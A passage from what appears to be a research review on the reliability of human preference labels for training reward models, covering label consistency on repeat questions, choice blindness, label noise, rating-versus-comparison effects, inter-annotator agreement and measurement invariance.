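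Choices between gambles are an alternative to payments. An experimenter could offer a labeller either the terse email for certain or a gamble that gives the polite email with probability p and the rude one otherwise. A labeller who is indifferent when p is 0.5 places the terse email halfway between the other two, and one who is indifferent when p is 0.1 places it a tenth of the way from the rude email to the polite one. Skalse and colleagues, building on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, show that consistent choices between gambles determine the order of average rewards as well as that of individual outcomes. A policy that mixes responses requires this information. However, psychologists have found many of the best-known inconsistencies in choices between gambles, and few labellers will have a settled view on a 10% chance of a rude email.

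### Other signs of a strong preference

Kaufmann and colleagues use a method called ResponseRank to try to recover the strength of preferences without asking labellers for a number. It relies on people often choosing faster when their preference is stronger. The method groups comparisons, for example by labeller, because some people are faster than others, and sorts each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster choices, while still scoring each winner above its loser. A group with only one comparison adds nothing beyond the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

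This idea is attractive because it assumes only that faster choices within a group reflect larger differences, not that response times are proportional to anything. The method can then order the differences, which is enough for an interval scale under suitable conditions. In simulations where the true scores were known, ResponseRank matched the standard method's accuracy using 61–83% of the data.

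It was less successful with human response times. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 crowdworkers and four judgements of each pair. They compared three signals of strength by how much each improved on standard training on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models:

- Response time performed poorly. The researchers suspect that the clock also included time spent rating several qualities and writing justifications.
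- Labellers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" gave a gain of 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.
- Agreement among the four labellers gave a gain of 3.0 points.

The gain from using agreement is useful to developers, but it doesn't show whether agreement measures how strongly people prefer a response or only how many prefer it. All four labellers would reject both the spelling mistake and the obviously dangerous advice, although the advice matters more. Agreement gives the reward model a better estimate of the vote on each pair, which could explain the gain even if votes don't measure importance. RewardBench 2 also tests whether a model ranks responses correctly, not whether the gaps between its scores are the right size. Kaufmann and colleagues developed a separate measure of the gaps, but calculating it exactly requires the true utilities,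 which no human dataset contains.

### Close differences and hidden ones

Dangerous advice that labellers overlook is an example of a general problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce votes near 50–50, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as small differences. Xing's model separates them by adding two terms:

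log-odds of picking A over B = d + a × (v(A) − v(B))

Here v is the value a labeller would assign after considering everything relevant, a is the attention they pay to the difference, and d is a default bias towards one response, such as a habit of picking the first.

Suppose A gets 60% of the votes, so the log-odds are about 0.4. With full attention (a = 1) and no default, A is better by 0.4. If attention is only 0.1, A is better by 4. If attention is full but the default favours A by 1.4, A is worse by 1. Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. For any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. Without defaults, the votes determine only the order, because any values that rank each pair as the majority does will fit, given suitable levels of attention.

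Collecting more data of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity. However, the proof allows attention and defaults to vary freely from pair to pair. Anyone who could justify treating attention as equal across similar pairs could recover some information about strength of preference, but the justification would have to come from outside the votes.

Uneven attention can even make the order wrong. In one of Xing's examples, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People pick A over B and A over C 60% of the time, but the difference between B and C is easy to see, so they pick B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right on every pair, but if each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C. A developer who picked the option with the highest score would therefore choose B.

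Low attention also makes labels less informative. In this range, the information in each label falls with the square of attention, so a labeller who is a tenth as attentive needs to supply about 100 times as many labels to provide the same information. A 50–50 vote could mean that two answers are equally good, or that labellers learned nothing useful about either.

Xing also tested how well one set of scores fits real votes from Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was circular, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. The average was 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Attention may not be the cause of the circularity, since pooling different people and prompts can also produce it.

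The misfit is real but small. For whole chatbots, averaged over many users and prompts, the gaps between scores summarise the votes fairly well. This supports the Bradley–Terry spacing better than the model's accuracy at predicting winners does. But the evidence concerns chatbots, not individual responses, and gaps that summarise votes well could still be a poor guide to how much the differences matter.

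Researchers would have to vary how much labellers can notice to tell whether two answers are close in value or differ in ways labellers miss. Xing suggests experiments that vary the time, information or AI assistance available. Suppose labellers prefer a safe medical answer to a dangerous one 60% of the time after a minute's reading, and 95% of the time after checking the dose. The fitted gap between the answers' scores would rise from 0.4 to 2.9, although neither answer had changed. If the rate stayed at 60%, researchers would have more reason to conclude that the answers were close in value.

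## Whether a person gives the same answer when asked again or asked differently

If 60% of labellers prefer a safe medical answer to a dangerous one, every labeller may be wavering, or two groups may hold firm and opposite views. Asking the same people again can distinguish these cases, because only people who waver will change their answers. Asking them differently, with ratings or new wording, tests how much their answers depend on the procedure.

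### The same pairs after three days

The most direct test with chatbot responses comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember personal details about their users. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One of three newer language models, chosen at random for each pair, wrote both answers, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Three days later, 10 participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 pairs (68%).

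Participants chose the same response again in 34 of 46 pairs (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". This pattern is what we would expect if labels are noisy measurements of a real quantity, since people should switch more often between close responses. But with so few pairs, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The researchers still considered the "slightly better" labels too inconsistent to use when testing their reward models.

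Some of the 24 changes may not be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same", as they did for 18% of pairs in the main dataset, and switching to that answer apparently counts as a change. But a language model had selected pairs with substantial differences, so people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

### How accurate a reward model could be

Suppose a labeller picks the polite email to the professor with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers. Two answers match if the labeller picks the polite email twice or the other email twice, so the chance of a match is

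p² + (1 − p)²

A labeller who agrees with themselves 68% of the time picks the more likely response with probability p = 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The best strategy for predicting these labels is to choose the more likely response every time, so even a reward model that represented the labeller's values perfectly would get one label in five wrong.

This estimate is rough. The 95% interval for self-agreement is roughly 57% to 78%, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 69% and 87%. The real uncertainty is greater because the 75 comparisons came from only 10 people. If participants remembered some of their answers and repeated them, p is lower than 0.8.

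The 80% ceiling also assumes that every pair is equally uncertain. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, instead use a model like Converse's, but for a single labeller, who judges a fraction η of pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If the labeller gives two different answers to a careful pair with probability δ/2, then

self-agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If careful answers never change, δ is 0 and self-agreement of 68% means the labeller was careful on 36% of pairs. A perfect predictor would get all of those right and half of the other 64%, for a total of 68%. So the accuracy ceiling lies somewhere between 68% and 80%, depending on the mix of stable and unstable answers.

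Liu and colleagues propose repeating questions to monitor labellers and basing part of their pay on consistency. They assume that a careful labeller rarely changes an answer. But a careful labeller who has no preference between two greetings will look as inconsistent as a careless one. Somebody who always picks the longer response will look perfectly consistent, so paying for consistency could encourage such shortcuts.

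The ceiling affects how good a reward model looks. The best model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices. Self-agreement of 73.9% on those pairs implies a ceiling between 74% and 85%, so the model could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) mistakenly treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper bound, and concludes that its model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap. By the same arithmetic, 71.4% agreement allows accuracy of up to 83%.

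### Larger studies of repeated choices

The larger repeat studies concern a moral question instead of chatbot responses. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the second of two experiments, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices and included the same six pairs twice, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

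People gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided the group. When a pop-up window asked them to confirm each choice, they went back on fewer than 2% of the repeated pairs, so misclicks probably explain few of the changed answers.

One of the divisive pairs of patients split the votes 53–47, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's choices would treat the two patients as almost equal. But people gave their usual answer 86% of the time, whereas someone who answered 10 to 20 times by tossing a coin would give their more frequent answer about 60% of the time. The even split therefore came mostly from people who disagreed with one another, and much less from people who had no view.

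In a similar study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one. If everyone departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, two answers from the same person would match 68% of the time, the same figure as in the study of chatbot memory. People changed their answers more often when the choice involved more trade-offs, which again fits the view that labels are noisy measurements.

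Independent errors cannot explain all the changes, though. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models' predictions overlapped less when the sessions were further apart. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. Their choices alone cannot show whether they had discovered what mattered to them or had grown tired and looked for a simpler rule.

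Participants in the kidney studies read short lists of features. A labeller comparing two long answers about tax law has more to overlook, so labellers may be less consistent than those participants were.

A group's overall preferences can be stable even when its members change their answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's comparisons of ways to place advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split the judgements into random halves, and estimated the preferences separately in each. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 means that the halves agree perfectly. An operational definition needs this kind of stability. But both halves used the same procedure, so any bias it introduced would appear in both.

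### Different scores for the same text

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where the same person had scored two items with nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points, their threshold for inconsistency.

That percentage needs careful interpretation because the prompts or responses differed in 71 of the 136 cases, and people can sensibly give different scores to two different answers to one question. A wider search in the paper's appendix used the same similarity threshold on nearly 44,000 pairs, and about 55% of them were inconsistent. The rate evidently depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

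Requiring the same prompt, response and chatbot left 44 cases, with differences of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the same accurate explanation of geocaching 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases using their four-way classification:

| Kind of response | Cases | Average difference |
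|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 |

These counts don't measure how common each kind is among all labels, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also provide little independent support for the classification. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they had already decided that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about a greeting.

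The 44 cases are also ratings rather than choices, so a person who lowers a response's score from 89 to 60 might still prefer it to every alternative. PRISM's scores reflect whole conversations, so the same greeting may have come before or after quite different exchanges.

### Missing a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether labellers notice when their answer has been changed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset. On the page after four of those trials, Wu presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to explain their choice. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces.

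Missing a swap doesn't show that the original choice was unstable. The page displayed only one response, so people had to remember a text they had just read to notice the swap, but they didn't have to judge the pair again. Some people also noticed without objecting, including nine who objected to no swaps but described them afterwards. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

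The explanations reveal more than the detection rate:

- In 69 cases (34.5%), people justified their original choice, for example by praising details that the response on the screen did not contain.
- In 42 cases (21%), they justified the swapped response. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.
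- In 71 cases (35.5%), the explanation was too vague to match either response.

The first group probably remembered why they had chosen as they did, which suggests they had a real reason. The second group shows how easily people can find reasons for a response they have just rejected, as the construction view would predict. Neither result shows what participants would choose if they saw both responses again, a test Wu leaves to future work. In an earlier experiment with faces, which Wu cites, the swaps did carry over into people's later choices.

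In ordinary labelling, nobody swaps the responses and the database stores the original click, so the 91% is also not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong.

### What random errors do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much wrong labels damage a reward model by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% reduced it by 4.5 points. The average gap between the scores of winners and losers shrank much faster. It halved in the small model when about 16% of labels were swapped, and in a larger model when 33% were.

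The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose 80% of labels favour the polite email, and a random fifth of all labels are then reversed. The polite email's share falls to 68%, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Most labels still favour it, but the fitted gap drops from 1.39 to 0.75. The same errors turn a 99–1 vote into roughly 79–21 and cut the gap from 4.60 to 1.35. Given enough data, random errors leave the order intact, but they compress large gaps more than small ones. Changing β, the strength of the penalty in RLHF, cannot undo this uneven compression.

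With limited data, the order also becomes less accurate. Wu used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses and judged the results with the undamaged one. The benefit shrank as the error rate rose, and it disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The damaged models' scores still kept rising, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the loss.

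In another version, Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. Wu links this result to choice blindness, but the experiment reversed every label on the close pairs, whereas labellers who waver over them would make those labels random.

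### Ratings against comparisons

A labeller who rates a polite email 6 and a terse one 4 should also pick the polite email when the two appear side by side. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca, an early chatbot. Some workers rated each response on its own, from 1 to 7, and others compared the pairs. The researchers counted the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one and equal ratings as a tie.

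They report that the two methods disagreed on 58% of pairs for humans and 59.4% for an AI judge. Their tables give these figures the other way round, so the human figure is probably 59.4%. Most of the disagreement involves ties:

| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both favour the same response | 27.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% |
| Ratings tie, comparisons pick a winner | 27.5% |
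| Ratings pick a winner, comparisons tie | 17.5% |
| They favour opposite responses | 14.2% |

Only the last row contains outright reversals. When both methods picked a winner, they picked the same one 66% of the time. A seven-point scale produces many ties, since two emails can both deserve a 5 even if one is slightly better. Ties cause much of the disagreement even when everybody uses the same method. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between human annotators were between calling a tie and picking a winner.

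Even the 14.2% overstates the effect of the method. Different groups of 13 workers did the ratings and the comparisons, so the figure includes ordinary disagreement between people. One worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when one side called the responses equal.

Choosing between ratings and comparisons could still affect which chatbot a developer prefers. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference chatbot's, the comparison-trained model raised the original chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the comparison-trained model no longer had an advantage, with a gain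 of 4.3 points against 5 for the rating-trained model.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used the same people for both methods. They had 33 computer science students rate and compare responses from 720 pairs in Anthropic's dataset, at different times and in a different order. The table shows how often one student's two methods agreed, and how often two students agreed when both made comparisons:

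| | Same verdict, counting ties | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| One student, ratings and comparisons | 60% | 12% |
| Two students, both comparing | 59% | 19% |

Changing the method altered the labels about as much as changing the person did by the first measure, but less by the second. The 12% rate of opposite winners is much lower than the 58% headline figure, but still large enough to matter for a developer who wants to mix ratings and comparisons in one dataset.

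Neither study had people make exactly the same comparison twice, so the results don't show how much of the mismatch came from the change of method and how much from ordinary inconsistency. If students gave the same verdict on only 65% of exact repeats, 60% agreement across methods would be almost as high as anyone could expect, but if they gave the same verdict on 95%, the change of method would account for most of the mismatch.

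Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that students mostly disagreed about different responses in the two formats. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the text. But only two students judged each item, so which items they disagreed about would depend a lot on chance, and the overlap would be low even if each item were equally difficult in both formats.

In the research on preference reversals, people consistently overpriced bets with a large prize. Neither of these studies establishes a comparable bias, such as a feature that regularly raises ratings but doesn't help in comparisons, so the reversals they found could be noise.

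### Changing the wording

Ghafouri and colleagues studied wording in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and 673 cases in which one person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these cases (35.7%). However, four of the pairs differed in substance, so different ratings for them can be correct. For example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asked about teenagers.

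A researcher judged the other three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of those cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. On the four pairs that differed in substance, the milder prompt was rated more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

| Equivalent pair | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
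|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The averages help separate random changes from systematic ones. More than a fifth of people changed their rating of the app prompt by over 30 points, but the changes nearly cancelled out, as random errors would. For the reactor, one person rated the two versions 100 and 0, and the average fell by 15 points, so the wording seems to have lowered the ratings systematically.

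The reactor result is the better evidence for constructed preferences, but it depends on the two requests being equivalent. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdowns, so a reader could reasonably find the first more worrying. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people about two pairs of reworded prompts and found a statistically significant shift for one pair.

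Their most widely applicable claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's ratings. They then simulated five-person panels, using 50 as the threshold for "harmful", and checked how the verdicts changed when they drew the panels only from the more consistent half of annotators. The 18.6% figure therefore does not come from repeated or reworded questions.

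An annotator whose ratings vary within a theme is not necessarily inconsistent, because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts. Someone who carefully distinguishes between prompts about self-harm will look less consistent than someone who rates them all near 100. This may partly explain why the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. In the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed with panels from the consistent half and 11 with panels from the inconsistent half. Some verdicts would probably change however the researchers divided the group. The result shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the removed annotators lacked real preferences.

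Wu cites experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to wording or display shifted people's preferences, although those researchers had chosen a quantity and were trying to steer labellers towards judging it.

### Changing the order

There is less direct evidence on whether the order in which labellers see two responses affects their choice. In an experiment that Wu describes, Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The experiment shows that people can be unaware of a position bias. But because the stockings were identical, even a weak bias could decide the choice, so the experiment does not show that position could outweigh a real difference in quality.

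In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students preferred the first response in 43% of comparisons and the second in 37%. Students also rated the first responses somewhat higher when they saw them separately, so Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute the gap to quality rather than position. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated some pairs of responses twice, the second time after a long delay and with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. This is reassuring, although staying within one point is easier than choosing the same response twice.

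None of these studies found that reversing the order of a pair overturned a large majority. Such a reversal would have been strong evidence against the view that labels are noisy readings. But none of the studies tested many ordinary preference labels by showing the same people the same pairs in both orders.

### Adding repeats to ordinary labelling

A developer could run that test by repeating some pairs exactly and others with a single change, such as reversed order or new wording. If labellers gave the same answer on 80% of exact repeats and 70% of reversed ones, the order would account for about 10 of the 30 percentage points of disagreement on reversed pairs, and the labellers' ordinary inconsistency would account for the rest.

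Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough to estimate each person's consistency, which seems too few. With 20 repeats and self-agreement of 68%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so a developer could not reliably distinguish that labeller from someone choosing at random. Across a pool of labellers, 500 repeats would reduce the margin to about four points.

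## Whether different people are reporting the same thing

Suppose two labellers compare drafts of an email to a professor, and one always picks the polite draft while the other always picks the terse one. Each is consistent, so asking them again will not settle their disagreement. They may want different things from an email, or they may understand the question differently. Other disagreements are errors, and most preference datasets don't record enough to distinguish these explanations.

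### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same answer. It can mislead because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller gives each answer. Suppose two labellers check 100 responses for safety problems. Each passes 90 and fails 10, but they never fail the same one.

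| | Comparing emails | Safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the first answer (A, or pass) | 40 | 80 |
| Both give the second answer (B, or fail) | 40 | 0 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked the materials for a benchmark. On one question, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time but had a kappa of 0. On another, where they must have used both answers about equally, 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985.

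This problem is smaller for preference labels. If developers shuffle the two responses, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. The 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46.

Weighted kappa also accounts for how far apart two answers are. With the usual quadratic weights on a five-point scale from "much prefer A" to "much prefer B", opposite strong preferences count as four times as much disagreement as opposite slight preferences. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two people.

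### How often labellers disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labellers each. The HelpSteer2 labellers scored every response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. They called a pair diverging if labellers preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight.

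| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The share of diverging pairs is hard to interpret because it rises with the number of labellers. If four people each pick the better response 90% of the time, they will disagree on 34% of pairs even though they share a standard. Pairs where labellers strongly prefer opposite responses are better evidence of a real conflict, since a mistake is less likely to produce a strong preference for the worse response.

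Filtering labels can make published agreement figures much higher. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a related set of direct comparisons, compared with 0.389 for the unfiltered HelpSteer2 scores. Some of the difference may come from the change from scores to comparisons, but the team also kept only the three closest labels for each pair, as it later did for HelpSteer3. If five people chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping only those three would produce perfect agreement from random labels.

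Smaller recent studies fall between these extremes. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Kappa rose to 0.78 for one of the easier sets, as we would expect if labels are noisy measurements of a real quantity. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% raw agreement on 300 pairs, but its three labellers were all native Chinese speakers doing PhDs and interested in computer science. People with so much in common may agree more than a chatbot's users would.

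Agreement also depends on the responses labellers see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others prefer a secular one, but they can't disagree about this if both responses are secular. When the researchers drew sets of four ordinary responses from a language model, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

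The Community Alignment dataset, built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. At least 10 people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which is enough to estimate how people would vote instead of guessing from one label.

The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries and found that preferences varied widely within each country. Each person's score averaged only a handful of choices, each coded on a scale such as 0 for traditional to 1 for secular. Most scores fell near the middle, but many were towards either end. Random clicking would also scatter scores around the middle, so the spread alone doesn't show how much of the variation comes from lasting differences in values.

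### Why labellers disagree

For *Diverging Preferences*, the researchers also read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, and these were the main ones:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
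| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Another user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described the server and the other imitated its command prompt, and both are sensible readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. Their examples make this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the labellers. Almost any two responses differ in length, so length can nearly always serve as an explanation. Someone who picked the shorter answer about necklaces might pick the longer one next week. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

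Their finding about reward models doesn't depend on these causes. They trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores and measured the average gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The gap was 1.57 points when labellers agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most called a tie. The model therefore scored pairs that sharply divided labellers more like pairs with an agreed winner than like ties.

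### Separating error from lasting disagreement

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how repeated questions can separate random error from lasting disagreement. They give each labeller a lean, equal to the probability of picking A minus the probability of picking B. Someone who always picks A has a lean of 1, someone who always picks B has a lean of −1, and someone who tosses a coin has a lean of 0. Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance of these leans across labellers. If repeated answers are independent, then

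disagreement between two people − one person's disagreement with themselves = τ/2

Votes split 50–50 if half the labellers always pick A and the other half always pick B, but also if everyone tosses a coin. Either way, two random labellers disagree 50% of the time. In the first case, nobody changes their answer when asked again, so τ is 1. In the second, labellers change their answers 50% of the time, so τ is 0.

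The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues gives a rough human example. When the vote on a pair of patients split 53–47, two random people would disagree about 50% of the time. People gave their own usual answer 86% of the time, which implies that they would contradict themselves about 24% of the time if asked twice. Lasting differences between people account for the remaining 26 percentage points, about half the disagreement.

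Subtracting the rate at which people disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with one another works only if both rates come from the same people judging the same pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers disagreed with one another 27% of the time, while participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* disagreed with themselves 32% of the time. Combining the two studies would give a negative variance, which is impossible.

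Repeated labels can't distinguish someone who wavers from someone who sees a tie and picks at random because the form requires an answer. To tell them apart, Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting some labellers say they have no preference. A developer could then average out errors, personalise the model where people differ, and ask for more information where many people have no preference. They tested this only in simulations, with 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 repeats for every pair. Developers would have to pool similar pairs to approach those numbers.

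### Different values or different readings

A lasting disagreement can still come from the wording of the instructions, as when one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Consistency checks miss this because each labeller sticks to their own reading. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a developer might personalise the chatbot if people want different things, but should rewrite the instructions if people read them differently.

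Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition by Meredith (1993):

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the answer, ξ is the person's level of the attribute, g is their group, and F is the distribution of answers. The equation requires people with the same level of the attribute to give the same distribution of answers, whatever their group. A maths question about cricket violates it if pupils who know the game do better than pupils who are equally good at maths but don't know the game.

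A test for differential item functioning checks whether people from different groups who have the same level of an attribute answer a question differently. To apply it to "helpful", researchers could show nurses and accountants pairs of responses in which one is more informative and the other more comforting, and ask which they would rather receive, which they would send to a friend, and which is more helpful. They would then compare the helpfulness answers of nurses and accountants who chose the comforting response equally often on the first two questions.

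Suppose nurses choose the comforting response more often than accountants on all three questions, but matched nurses and accountants call it more helpful equally often. The two groups then have different values but use "helpful" the same way. If matched nurses instead call the comforting response more helpful 60% of the time and matched accountants 25% of the time, the word probably means different things to the two groups.

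This test works only if the matching questions mean the same thing to both groups. If nurses read all three questions differently from the other group, researchers could mistake this for a difference in values. Researchers must also know which groups to compare, and people within one profession may read "helpful" in different ways. Interviews can help with both problems.

Comparing two responses removes the effect of one group giving higher ratings across the board, because the higher ratings benefit both responses equally. Metric invariance, a weaker requirement, allows this difference as long as both groups' ratings respond to the attribute in the same way. Comparisons don't remove differences in how groups interpret "helpful", because these lead them to favour different responses.

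Researchers in related fields already collect suitable data. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits a measurement model to hate speech ratings in which people answered several questions about each comment, such as whether it insults or dehumanises people. If a preference dataset records only which response each labeller preferred, researchers have nothing to match labellers on.

### What anonymous labels hide

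If nobody knows which labels came from the same person, even an unlimited number of comparisons may not reveal what types of labeller there are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with two types of people who have exactly opposite tastes. Suppose half of labellers like long answers and the other half like short ones equally strongly. If a labeller who likes long answers picks a response with probability 88%, one who likes short answers picks it with probability 12%. Every pair therefore gets a 50–50 vote, as it would if everyone chose at random.

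The problem can arise even when only part of the population is evenly split. If 20% of labellers are divided equally between two groups with opposite preferences, replacing that 20% with people who toss coins would leave the vote on every pair unchanged, whatever the other 80% prefer.

Offering three responses can separate the two cases. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer score −2, 0 and 2 for people who like length, and the reverse for people who like brevity. Under Luce's choice rule, people would choose as follows:

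| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like length, half like brevity | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone chooses at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics to show that, with an unlimited number of people, having each person choose once among three responses is enough to recover the whole mix of tastes. The theorem assumes that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, that these features vary enough, and that people's tastes are unrelated to which responses they see. Collecting many varied comparisons from each identifiable person would also work, but the number needed grows with the complexity of the reward model.

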